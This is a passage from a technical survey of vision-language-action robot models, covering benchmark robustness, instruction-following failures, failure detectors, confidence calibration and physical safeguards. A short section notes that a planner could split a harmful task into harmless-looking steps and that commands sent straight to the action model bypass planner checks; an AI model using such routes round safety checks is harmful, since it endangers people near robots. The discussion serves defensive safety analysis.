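| Place | A cup 20 cm further left | Finding the cup in the image | Movements that reach the new position |
| Combination of skills | Put the bowl on the stove, then turn it on | The order of the steps | Each step, and starting one where another ended |
| Embodiment | Folding shirts with a larger arm | What a folded shirt looks like | How that arm moves and what it can reach |

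RT-2's early results fit this division, since web training helped it recognise symbols but taught it no new movements. New wording is the easiest case, because a planner can rewrite the request before it reaches the action model. The system in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for every request, but the planner could not help when the camera moved, and the success rate fell by 79 percentage points to 9.8%.

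New objects can still require new demonstrations. In *榜单之外* (2026), 许丽思 describes a 48-hour contest in Shanghai in which 15 teams adapted the same open VLA to the same type of robot. The organisers' 647 demonstrations did not cover some test objects, such as star fruit and green peppers, so the teams had to record their own. One team added more than a hundred demonstrations that matched the test poorly, and its later scores did not beat its first-round score.

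### Moved cameras and arms

*LIBERO-Plus* changes one condition at a time. *DIVA* lists between 1,076 and 1,601 variants for each type of change, so a gap of five points between two models is unlikely to be chance. The table includes NEO-VLA, a 2-billion-parameter model that Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Pixels to Actions*. The NEO-VLA and π0.5 scores come from the comparison in that paper. The other scores come from *LIBERO-Plus*.

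| Success rate | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| Camera | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% | 94.5% |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| Wording | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 80.8% | 91.7% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
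| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 89.0% | 96.9% |
| Layout of objects | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 84.5% | 82.4% |

The three older models' performance dropped most when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed, though π0-FAST did relatively well with a moved camera. Moving the camera changes which command is correct for a given picture. In the extreme case, a camera on the opposite side of the table shows an object on the left when the arm has to move right.

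A wrist camera helps because it moves with the gripper. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one succeeded in 16.8% of trials when the main camera moved. The coordinates a model uses for its actions also matter. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) replaced fixed world coordinates with a local frame inferred from the model's observations. Success improved most with changed cameras, where it reached 69.7%, and with changed starting poses, where it reached 66.0%.

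Newer models are more robust, but their weaknesses differ. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 that scored 96.8% on LIBERO and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus, where it did worst with changed starting poses (60.8%) and cameras (65.7%). *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a world action model that scored 96.2% with changed starting poses but 60.9% with moved cameras and 58.4% with new layouts. The model's overall score of 87.8% is too high to match these figures if the test used the benchmark's usual number of variants, so the figures are best treated as a rough pattern.

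### Moved objects and changed goals

The layout category in LIBERO-Plus combines two changes. Extra objects on the table had little effect on several models, but moving the target object caused large drops. LIBERO-PRO tests new positions separately and adds new goals. These are the scores that Fan and colleagues report:

| Success rate | New look of objects | New positions | New wording | New goals |
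|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| X-VLA | 79.0% | 0.8% | 96.8% | 6.8% |
| NEO-VLA | 84.3% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 6.3% |

Li and colleagues measured higher scores for π0.5 with new positions and goals, but even those were far below its standard score.

*RageVLA* (2026) points out that changes in appearance and wording leave the layout and task the same as in training, so a model can succeed by replaying a learned movement. The high scores on these tests therefore do not show that the model understood the scene.

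Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of replay. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved more than 0.2 units in the simulator, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

In a test of a new combination of skills, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

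### When the scene overrides the instruction

If each training scene comes with only one task, a model can choose the right movement without using the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instructions from LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials, π0.5 in 51.7% and π0 in 18.5%. All three did badly on LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene and only the instruction identifies the task.

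The problem also appears outside LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a robot will follow instructions.

Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, which keeps familiar LIBERO scenes but gives new instructions the robot could carry out. They recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether it touched the object from the original training task. It could touch both in one trial.

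| Share of trials | Touched the named object | Touched the old target | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The models had some ability to carry out the new instructions. On one group of tasks, average success rose from 20% to 40% when the researchers removed the old target from the scene. The old target seems to have biased the models towards the familiar movement.

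A model can also react to a word without connecting it to an object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which the red object was always at the bottom of the scene during training. When the researchers moved it to the top, the word "red" could still make the arm move down.

One remedy is to run the policy with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference, much like the guidance in π0.7:

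$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

If the policy would move the arm 4 cm to the right without an instruction and 1 cm to the right with it, then setting $\omega$ to 2 moves the arm 4 + 2 × (1 − 4) = −2 cm, or 2 cm to the left. When a separately trained policy made the prediction without language, this method raised π0.5's success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%.

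### π0.7 in unfamiliar kitchens

More varied training can reduce this bias. In π0.7's training data, robots cleared tables by putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 followed the instruction much more often than earlier models did. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though it had only seen food moved from the fridge to the microwave. Generated subgoal images were critical for success on this task.

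The air fryer experiment shows how far π0.7 could get with a new appliance. The developers had not collected demonstrations of the task and tried three ways of directing the robot:

- With only the prompt "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", the robot made a few false starts, completed part of the task and did not finish.
- When a person told it what to do at each stage, for example to open the fryer or pick up the potato, it did much better.
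- The developers then used instructions from such coaching sessions to train a high-level policy, which chose the steps itself. The robot did roughly as well with this policy as with a live coach, without any new demonstrations by remote control.

The results omit the number of air fryer trials, so the robot's reliability is unclear. The task was also not entirely new, because after a long search the developers found two training episodes in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket in a home, and related data in DROID. These episodes looked quite different from the new task, which suggests that π0.7 combined skills instead of copying one recording. But people supplied the plan in both successful versions, so the experiment is stronger evidence that π0.7 can carry out unfamiliar steps than that it can work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance.

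### Folding shirts with a different robot

The developers also tested π0.7 on folding a T-shirt with two UR5e industrial arms. All of its training demonstrations of laundry folding came from other robots, mostly a smaller, lighter one with two arms. People operating the smaller robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the shirt from straight above, which suits their shape better.

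For comparison, ten expert operators each made three attempts by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of experience across all robots, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e pair and had no warm-up.

| | Average progress | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |

The similar success rates are impressive but imprecise, because a success rate of 80% over 30 trials has a margin of error of about 14 points. The operators' 80.6% is also not a whole number of successes in 30 trials, and there is no trial count for π0.7. The operators might have improved quickly with practice, so the result does not show that π0.7 matches people who know this robot.

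π0.7's training data also included other tasks on the UR5e pair, so only the combination of this robot and this task was new. Handling a robot absent from the main training data is harder, and Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 still relied on demonstrations of each task to learn such robots.

Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% on unseen tasks or combinations of task and robot, and often more than 90% on familiar ones. They acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to be sure what is unseen.

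Their best evidence for what causes this generalisation comes from training one model without the 20% of the robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short unfamiliar tasks, although both had the same amount of data. NitroGen's transfer to new games also depended on what its training games covered.

### What NEO-VLA shows about retained understanding

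NEO-VLA has no separate vision encoder. A few small layers convert image patches into vectors, and the backbone processes them together with the words. A flow-matching expert then reads the backbone's keys and values at several depths. NEO-VLA has no action tokens, so it is a test of co-training without putting text and actions in the same tokens.

Fan and colleagues compared two ways of training the same model for robot control. One used only robot data, and the other added questions and other image-and-text examples, with a next-token loss weighted at 0.1. They used the clean-to-random test on RoboTwin 2.0, in which a policy trains only on clean scenes and then has to act in randomised ones (*PerturBot*, 2026).

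| | Before robot training | Robot data only | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D (diagrams) | 82.9% | No valid text | 82.3% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 76.6% | No valid text | 76.4% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 66.8% | No valid text | 68.4% |
| RoboTwin, clean to random | – | 10.7% | 69.4% |

Co-training preserved the backbone's abilities and produced a far better policy. This is strong evidence that co-training helps under these conditions, but weaker evidence that language understanding caused the improvement. The extra images may have kept the model's visual features general, which would help in randomised scenes even if the ability to answer questions made no difference.

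The comparison also lacks a score for the robot-only model in clean scenes, so we can't tell whether that model generalised badly or had learned the tasks badly in the first place. Clean and randomised scores can differ greatly. Fast-WAM, another model in the same paper, succeeded in 77.8% of clean trials and 1.9% of randomised ones.

The damage from robot-only training may also depend on the training recipe. NEO-VLA's action loss changes the backbone, so knowledge insulation might have protected some of what the robot-only model lost. Even though NEO-VLA retained its understanding, it scored only 3.0% with new positions and 6.3% with new goals on LIBERO-PRO.

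### Rankings on physical robots

Independent tests on physical robots avoid some of the problems of simulation. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators in different places run two policies on a task and report which they prefer. A program combines these comparisons into a ranking. The original study used more than 600 comparison episodes to rank seven policies.

The leaderboard depends on evaluators finishing their assigned tests. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The state of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to test policies but often left their evaluations incomplete. The leaderboard now marks models with few tests. One model competing for first place, from the Chinese start-up Spirit, had few tests, so its rank was uncertain.

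NVIDIA reports that rankings on its simulated benchmark RoboLab correlate strongly with those on RoboArena. In RoboLab's largest group of trials, π0-FAST succeeded 8.8% of the time, a model with binned tokens 2.7% and π0 1.9%. All three ranked near the bottom, and their success rates were far below their scores on familiar tasks.

RoboChallenge ranks models on Table30, a set of 30 tasks performed with physical robot arms. According to 许丽思, the best success rate rose from a little over 40% to almost 70% in the year to November 2026. Developers receive demonstrations of the tasks, so Table30 mainly measures how well a model learns tasks it has been shown.

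### Tokens, co-training or better data

Putting actions in the same tokens as language does not by itself prevent the failures in these tests. Zhou and colleagues grouped models by how they produce actions into five families, including token-based, continuous and flow-based models. All five families scored above 70% on LIBERO but did much worse on LIBERO-PRO.

The evidence that action tokens help models generalise is mixed. With a moved camera, π0-FAST, which uses tokens, succeeded in 66.4% of trials and π0 in 15.8%, but π0-FAST did worse than π0 with changed lighting and backgrounds. Sun and colleagues compared FAST with regression heads on the same backbone and found that the regression heads did better with moved cameras. The binned model's low score on RoboLab also suggests that using tokens is not enough.

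A more likely explanation is that π0's flow loss damaged its backbone, as Driess and colleagues suspected. π0.5, which is trained on action tokens and web data but uses a flow-matching expert to control the robot, was more robust than both on every LIBERO-Plus category. NEO-VLA, which uses no action tokens, did better than π0.5 on most of them.

The best evidence that a shared format helps comes from Grover and colleagues, who found that combining co-training with actions written as digits produced a larger gain than the two did separately. The shared format may therefore make co-training more effective, although the experiment covered only four simulated tasks.

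The case for co-training and varied robot data is stronger because NEO-VLA and π0.7 each provide a direct comparison. In *StarVLA-α*, however, additional robot pretraining roughly halved success on one benchmark, perhaps because the data did not suit its tasks. A stronger backbone probably helps too, since RT-2 gained from web-trained weights. But on LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 and NEO-VLA can recognise an object and still fail to reach it in a new place. To isolate the effect of action tokens, researchers would need to co-train the same backbone with and without them, then test both on new positions and goals.

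## Safety and reliability when a language model issues the commands

Most of the failures in those tests happened in simulation and did no damage, but a wrong movement by a physical robot can break a glass or injure someone. Writing actions as tokens adds some kinds of failure, such as a wrong digit that sends the arm 5 cm off course, but the most common kinds also occur in models that move the robot with a flow-matching head. The probability a model gives each action token could serve as a warning sign, but neither kind of model yet gives a reliable warning.

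### What one wrong token does

How far a wrong token moves the robot depends on what the token stands for. The examples below assume that each command ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 moves the gripper 5 cm.

| Output | Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Binned tokens | Bin 167 instead of 166 | One number is off by 0.4 mm for one time step |
| Binned tokens | Bin 20 instead of 166 | One number is off by 5.7 cm for one time step |
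| Digits | 651 instead of 650 | One number is off by 0.1 mm for one time step |
| Digits | 150 instead of 650 | One number is off by 5 cm for one time step |
| FAST, four time steps | First coefficient 4 instead of 3 | All four commands are off by 2.5 mm, or 1 cm in total |
| NAT | Wrong first token | The first 16 commands change, and later ones may too |

When FAST's commands are changes in position, errors in them add up. In a chunk of $N$ commands, raising the first coefficient by one changes each command by $0.1/\sqrt{N}$ and their sum by $0.1\sqrt{N}$. With 20 commands, or one second on LIBERO, that change puts each command off by 1.1 mm and leaves the gripper 2.2 cm from where it should be.

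A policy such as OpenVLA can correct a bad command because it receives a new image after each one. Averaging overlapping action chunks also limits errors. If one of VLA-0's eight predictions for a time step is 150 instead of 650, averaging reduces the resulting error from 5 cm to 0.6 cm. Neither remedy helps much with the gripper, since opening it briefly can be enough to drop a glass.

Most wrong tokens are probably close to the right one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, gave OpenVLA 20 rewordings of each instruction and compared the first command for each rewording with the first command for the original instruction. All six movement numbers matched for 10% to 43% of the rewordings, depending on the task suite. But the average difference was three to six bins out of 256, and the gripper command agreed more than 99% of the time. OpenVLA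 seems to have learned which bins are neighbours, even though its training loss does not depend on their order.

### Format checks, range checks and open-loop execution

A program can reject some bad outputs before the robot moves by counting the numbers in them, for example when a model writes 13 numbers instead of 14. The same check works for FAST, whose tokens must expand into a fixed number of coefficients, such as 140 for 20 commands of seven numbers each. With binned tokens, the decoding program can prevent a wrong count by allowing only action tokens and stopping after the right number.

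The program then needs a replacement command. Asking the model again, as in VLM2VLA, takes time. A command of all zeros stops an arm that receives changes in position, but an arm that receives joint angles would swing to the pose the zeros specify. Holding the last measured position is safer for such an arm, though not for a humanoid mid-step.

Bins have a safety advantage because no token represents a value outside the allowed range. A regression or flow-matching head can output any number, so a program has to clip values outside the range. A range check would still accept 150 when the correct value is 650, since both are within the range. Limiting the change from one command to the next would catch that jump, but a strict limit also blocks fast movements that the task requires.

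Streaming leaves less time for such checks, because the robot starts moving before a program can inspect the whole chunk.

The longer a robot runs open-loop, carrying out commands without a new observation, the longer a mistake can last. In the *FailureSpot* (2026) tests, π0 predicted 50 commands at a time and π0-FAST predicted 10, but both carried out only five before taking a new observation. In tests by Jawaid and colleagues, the NAT policy that apparently closed its gripper above the grapes carried out 16, about half a second of movement at 30 Hz. A format or range check is unlikely to catch this kind of mistake, because a slightly high gripper position is a valid command.

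### Failures that occur without action tokens

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, recorded failures of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which both move the robot with a flow-matching head. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to label the type and time of each failure from video. These are the results for GR00T on LIBERO-X, a variant of LIBERO with harder conditions, and on eight tasks with a physical arm.

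| Share of failures | LIBERO-X (1,258 failures) | Physical arm (254 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the wrong object | 37.0% | 1.2% |
| Got stuck or made no progress | 14.1% | 12.2% |
| Took the object to the wrong place | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Knocked over, pushed away or dropped an object | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Placed or inserted the object badly | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Did not grasp the object securely | 9.0% | 56.7% |
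| Did not open or close something properly | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Other | 2.1% | 1.6% |

These failures probably come from what the policy learned, such as a habit of repeating a familiar movement regardless of the instruction. Action tokens can't have caused them directly. The failures can also look like competent behaviour, as when a robot smoothly picks up the wrong bottle.

### Do token probabilities warn of failure?

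A token-based model computes a probability for each token it picks. If the model is unsure where to move, these probabilities should be low. Zollo and Zemel averaged them over one command to get a confidence score and asked whether it matched the success rate. The score is well calibrated if the robot succeeds in 80% of the trials for which it reports 80% confidence. To measure the mismatch, they sorted the trials by confidence into 12 groups of equal size and computed

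$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of trials in group $m$ and $N$ the total.

One study tested four token-based models on LIBERO, with 500 trials per suite, and measured each model's confidence before the first movement. The average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 0.046 for MolmoAct on LIBERO-Object to 0.381 for OpenVLA on the long tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in only 53% of those long trials, so its confidence was least reliable where a warning would have been most useful. UniVLA, whose tokens stand for learned, compressed actions, had the opposite problem on LIBERO-Spatial. It succeeded in 97% of trials but had a gap of 0.162, so its confidence must have been mostly too low.

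Two simple corrections helped. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced OpenVLA's error by up to about 40%, while the robot still acted on the original wording. The second correction adjusts each of a command's numbers separately, because some were up to twice as badly calibrated as others. It learns a scale $\alpha_d$ and an offset $\beta_d$ for each number $d$ from a set of earlier trials:

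$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \sigma(\alpha_d\, p_d + \beta_d),$$

where $p_d$ is the probability of the chosen token, $D$ is the count of numbers, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. In some cases this reduced the error by almost 20%.

A well-calibrated model may still be unable to identify which trials will fail. OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of trials on LIBERO-Object, so a program that reported 88% confidence on every trial would be perfectly calibrated there but could not distinguish failures from successes. When Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence with the model's average for the suite, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome generally changed little. This suggests that the token probabilities contained little information about individual trials.

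*SAFE* (2025) tests this more directly. Its detector, also called SAFE, is a small network that takes as input the VLA's last internal state before the output. It trains on successful and failed trials of some tasks, and the table shows how well it works on others. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector gives a failed trial a higher failure score than a successful one, so guessing gives 50%.

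| ROC-AUC on new LIBERO tasks | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four scores based on token probabilities | 54% | 69% | – |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 65% | 75% | 75% |
| SAFE, feed-forward version | 73% | 80% | 73% |

OpenVLA's token probabilities were barely better than guessing at detecting failed trials, while its internal state was much more informative. LIBERO ends a trial as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed trials last longer, and a detector could score well just by counting time steps. To prevent this, SAFE compared all trials of a task at the same point in time.

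The detectors performed much worse on a physical arm. The developers collected 30 successful and 30 failed trials of π0-FAST on each of 13 tasks, and no detector exceeded 64% on new tasks. They suspect that the failures were too varied to share a recognisable pattern.

Calibration also changes during a task. Zollo and Zemel found that it improved until about halfway through and then stopped improving or got worse. A model can assign high confidence to its next command even when the task can no longer succeed, such as after a bottle has fallen over. In one trial of putting a wine bottle on a rack, OpenVLA's confidence dropped before the gripper reached the bottle, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. A rule that stopped the robot when confidence was low near an object would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a trial that succeeded.

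### Warning signs from a flow-matching head

A flow-matching head has no token probabilities, but a program can run it several times with different starting noise and measure how much the actions vary. This detected π0's failures about as well as SAFE did. Sampling ten actions instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while SAFE takes less than a millisecond.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, avoid both the extra samples and the need to record failures. Their detector raises an alarm if either of two scores is too high. The first measures how unusual the action head's internal state is compared with the states it produces on the training data:

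$$s = \max_i\,(f_i-\mu_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (f_i-\mu_i).$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for command $i$ in the chunk, and $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of such vectors in the training data. The starting noise used to compute $f_i$ is always the same, so a change in the score reflects a change in the scene.

The second score measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Suppose the previous chunk put the gripper at 30, 31 and 32 cm over the next three steps. If the new chunk gives 30, 31.2 and 32.1 cm, the average disagreement is 0.1 cm. If it gives 30, 28 and 26 cm, the average disagreement is 3 cm. The detector divides the average disagreement by the distance the gripper covers in the new chunk, because a small disagreement matters more in a slow, precise movement. It also smooths the score over time, since a single change of plan is often harmless.

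On six physical tasks, the combined detector scored between 0.63 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 means it finds every failure without a false alarm. It added 1.3% to π0.5's computing time. The results were generally weaker for π0.5 than for X-VLA, a smaller model.

Chunks can be compared without a flow-matching head. A simpler version of the comparison in *SAFE* reached 81% on new tasks with π0-FAST and 69% with π0. It can't work with OpenVLA, which outputs one command at a time, so its outputs don't overlap.

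Seligmann and colleagues warn that their detector can miss failures in which the robot behaves consistently, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction. They say nobody should rely on it alone for safety around people.

### How many alarms come in time

A detector can prevent damage only if it raises the alarm before the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues trained a small network on the backbone's internal state, using only the part of each failed trial before the failure. They then looked for an alarm threshold that would keep false alarms below a chosen limit and catch a chosen share of failures in time. If the calibration data could not support both guarantees, the procedure did not set a threshold.

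With a limit of 20% false alarms and a target of catching 35% of failures in time, the procedure set a threshold in seven of 14 runs on LIBERO-X. These are the averages for those seven:

| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged in time | 58.1% | 37.0% |
| Successful trials with a false alarm | 10.4% | 15.5% |

On new tasks, the detector missed or was too late to flag almost two thirds of the failures. The guarantee holds only if the new trials resemble the calibration data. On new tasks, false alarms stayed within the limit in five of the seven runs, and early detection reached its target in four.

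The value of an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails. If $\pi$ is the share of trials that fail, the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$\frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}},$$

where TPR is the share of failures flagged and FPR the share of successful trials with a false alarm. GR00T failed in 58% of the LIBERO-X trials. With the rates for familiar tasks, about 89% of alarms would then be correct. For a robot that fails in only 5% of trials, the same detector would be right 23% of the time. Its users would stop the robot for nothing in about three cases out of four, and might start to ignore the alarms.

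*VLA-Scope* (2026) describes two successors to SAFE: SAFE-CAST, which adds contrasting images and wording to the detector's training, and ActProbe, which uses the size and consistency of the movements. Podolinsky and colleagues compared several detectors with a score for early detection, on which a detector that flagged equal shares of failed and successful trials would get 20. On five groups of new simulated tasks, their own detector scored 39 to 48, SAFE 30 to 51, and ActProbe 14 to 30. On new tasks with the physical arm, their detector scored 26 and SAFE 25, so neither was much better than chance. These scores are noisy because each run had only 12 to 14 successful trials for calibration.

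An alarm also needs a useful response. In a few demonstrations, an alarm paused the robot, another program moved the gripper towards the right place, and the VLA then finished the task. The researchers did not measure how often this works. Stopping is simpler, but it can be the wrong response if the robot is holding a full pan.

### Does the written plan match the movement?

Some VLAs write what they are about to do, which could let a person or a program stop a bad action before it happens, but only if the model's actions match the text.

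Yi and colleagues' model rarely succeeded without its step-by-step reasoning, which shows that the text influences movement in some systems, but not that each sentence describes the action that follows. In π0.5, the action expert receives the written sub-task as an input and can produce movements that don't follow it, as with any instruction. In Fang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 touched the object from the old task about twice as often as the one named in the instruction, so someone reading only the instruction would often have expected the wrong movement. A written plan may not predict movement any better, since it reaches the expert in the same way.

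A direct test of whether a model's written plan controls its actions would replace the plan with a different one just before the model acts. For example, an experimenter could change "pick up the cup" to "pick up the spoon". If the arm still goes to the cup, the text does not control the movement. The closest result is from *3A-VLA*, whose game agent usually failed to carry out both of two opposite instructions in the same scene.

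Since VLM2VLA writes each movement in both words and numbers, a program could compare the two before the arm moves and reject the command if the words describe a downward movement but the numbers would move the arm up. This would catch contradictions about direction, but not a mistake about which object to approach.

A program could extend the predicted path to check whether it leads to the object in the plan. This is difficult early in a movement. If a cup and a spoon lie 10 cm apart and the gripper is 50 cm away, the directions to them differ by only about 11 degrees. By the time the path clearly leads to one of them, the gripper may be close to it.

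A vision-language model can also check a step by comparing images from before and after it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did for VLM2VLA. This can detect that the robot chose the wrong object, but only after the robot has moved it. The checking model makes mistakes too, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 did when judging how far a task had progressed.

### Who refuses a harmful request

A chatbot can refuse a harmful request in words, but RT-2 can't do so during a robot task because its decoding is restricted to action tokens. A flow-matching head doesn't output text either. Such models could refuse only by keeping the robot still or moving it away. Their training does little to teach this, since demonstrations normally show a person carrying out the request.

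According to Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, restricting the model's output to physical actions minimises the usual content risks of generative models. This holds for harmful text, but a request to pour water over a power strip is dangerous because of the action. The card therefore recommends pairing the VLA with a reasoning model that judges whether a request is safe.

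It is less clear whether robot training removes refusals the backbone had learned. Models that lose the ability to write, as OpenVLA and the robot-only version of NEO-VLA largely did, can't refuse in words. Co-training can preserve a backbone's general abilities, but tests of those abilities don't measure how a model responds to harmful requests. Even if the backbone still refuses in writing, the robot may move anyway, because an action expert can compute a movement without waiting for text. Researchers would have to test the text and the movement separately, using the same requests before and after robot training.

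In the two-level system, ER 2 can refuse by not sending an instruction to the action model. Google DeepMind reports in the model card that ER 2 complies with content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash. It also reports significant gains in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, but gives no figures. Its ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of judgement, for example whether a model recognises that a situation could injure someone. A high score would show that the planner can recognise a danger, but the robot could still fail to avoid it.

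Dividing the work between a planner and an action model also creates safety gaps. The planner might split a harmful task into steps that look harmless, such as "pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the glass". The action model receives one step at a time and may have no information that the bottle contains bleach. Someone who can send instructions directly to the action model also bypasses any safety checks in the planner.

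In ER 2's card, the developer also tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. This could include household robots, which could easily damage property. ER 2 can therefore add protection, but under its developer's terms, users should not rely on it to prevent injuries.

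As with other neural networks, deliberately manipulated images or instructions can mislead these models, and here the result may be a harmful movement.

### Safeguards outside the model

For physical safety, the On-Device 2 card recommends hardware-specific safety mechanisms and low-level controllers that avoid collisions, keep the robot balanced and limit its force. Google DeepMind tracked collision rates and movement quality for specific robots but did not include the results in the card. The card also does not cover the risks of robots that move around or control their whole body.

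The simplest safeguards limit speed and force. Industrial robots in manual mode, with a person close by, commonly move at no more than 25 cm per second. At that speed, an arm can still travel 10 cm in the 400 milliseconds between two of GR00T's predictions on LIBERO-X. A lower speed does make a collision less harmful, since halving the speed cuts the arm's kinetic energy to a quarter. But a force limit that is safe for a padded gripper may not be safe when the gripper holds a knife, and neither limit stops the robot from putting the wrong thing in a glass.

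A control barrier function limits movement according to how close the robot is to danger. It is a number $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe, such as the distance to a wall. A filter then looks for the command $u$ closest to the VLA's command $u_{\text{VLA}}$ that doesn't let $h$ fall too quickly:

$$\min_u \|u-u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

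Here $x$ is the robot's measured state and $\gamma$ sets how conservative the filter is. With $\gamma = 2$ per second, the gripper may approach the wall at up to 20 cm per second from 10 cm away, but only 4 cm per second from 2 cm away. If the VLA commands 30 cm per second from 10 cm away, the filter reduces it to 20. The filter works the same way whether the command came from tokens or from an action head.

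The filter depends on sensors to locate obstacles. If they miss a glass or a child's hand, $h$ does not include it and the filter cannot protect it. The filter also has to run at every control step with new measurements, because checking a two-second chunk of actions only at the start would not protect someone who reaches in halfway through.

Another approach is to train the model itself to avoid unsafe behaviour. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which a model practises by trial and error and receives a reward for completing tasks and a separate cost for unsafe events such as collisions. In general form, the training problem is

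$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $R$ for the total reward, $C$ for the total cost and $d$ for the limit. This can teach a model to take a longer path around a vase, which a filter that only changes the next command may not find. But the limit applies to the average. If each collision costs 1 and $d$ is 0.01, a model that crashes once in 100 trials meets it. The limit also covers only the events that somebody included in the cost, under conditions like those in training.

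Safety standards cover both the robot and its workplace. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025 and requires a risk assessment of the whole installation, as well as protective functions such as an emergency stop. People may work near a moving robot if, for example, the system keeps a safe distance or limits the force of any contact. If a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second and the system takes half a second to detect them and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. An arm that keeps moving towards the person at 1 metre per second covers another 0.5 metres, so the system has to react when they are at least 1.3 metres apart.

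Such a distance is practical around a factory cell, but a robot can't keep it while handing someone a cup. A home robot therefore has to rely more on force limits and on its model to choose safe actions. The protective functions should work whatever commands the model sends, so they can protect against both a misplaced digit and a badly learned movement if they can measure the danger.
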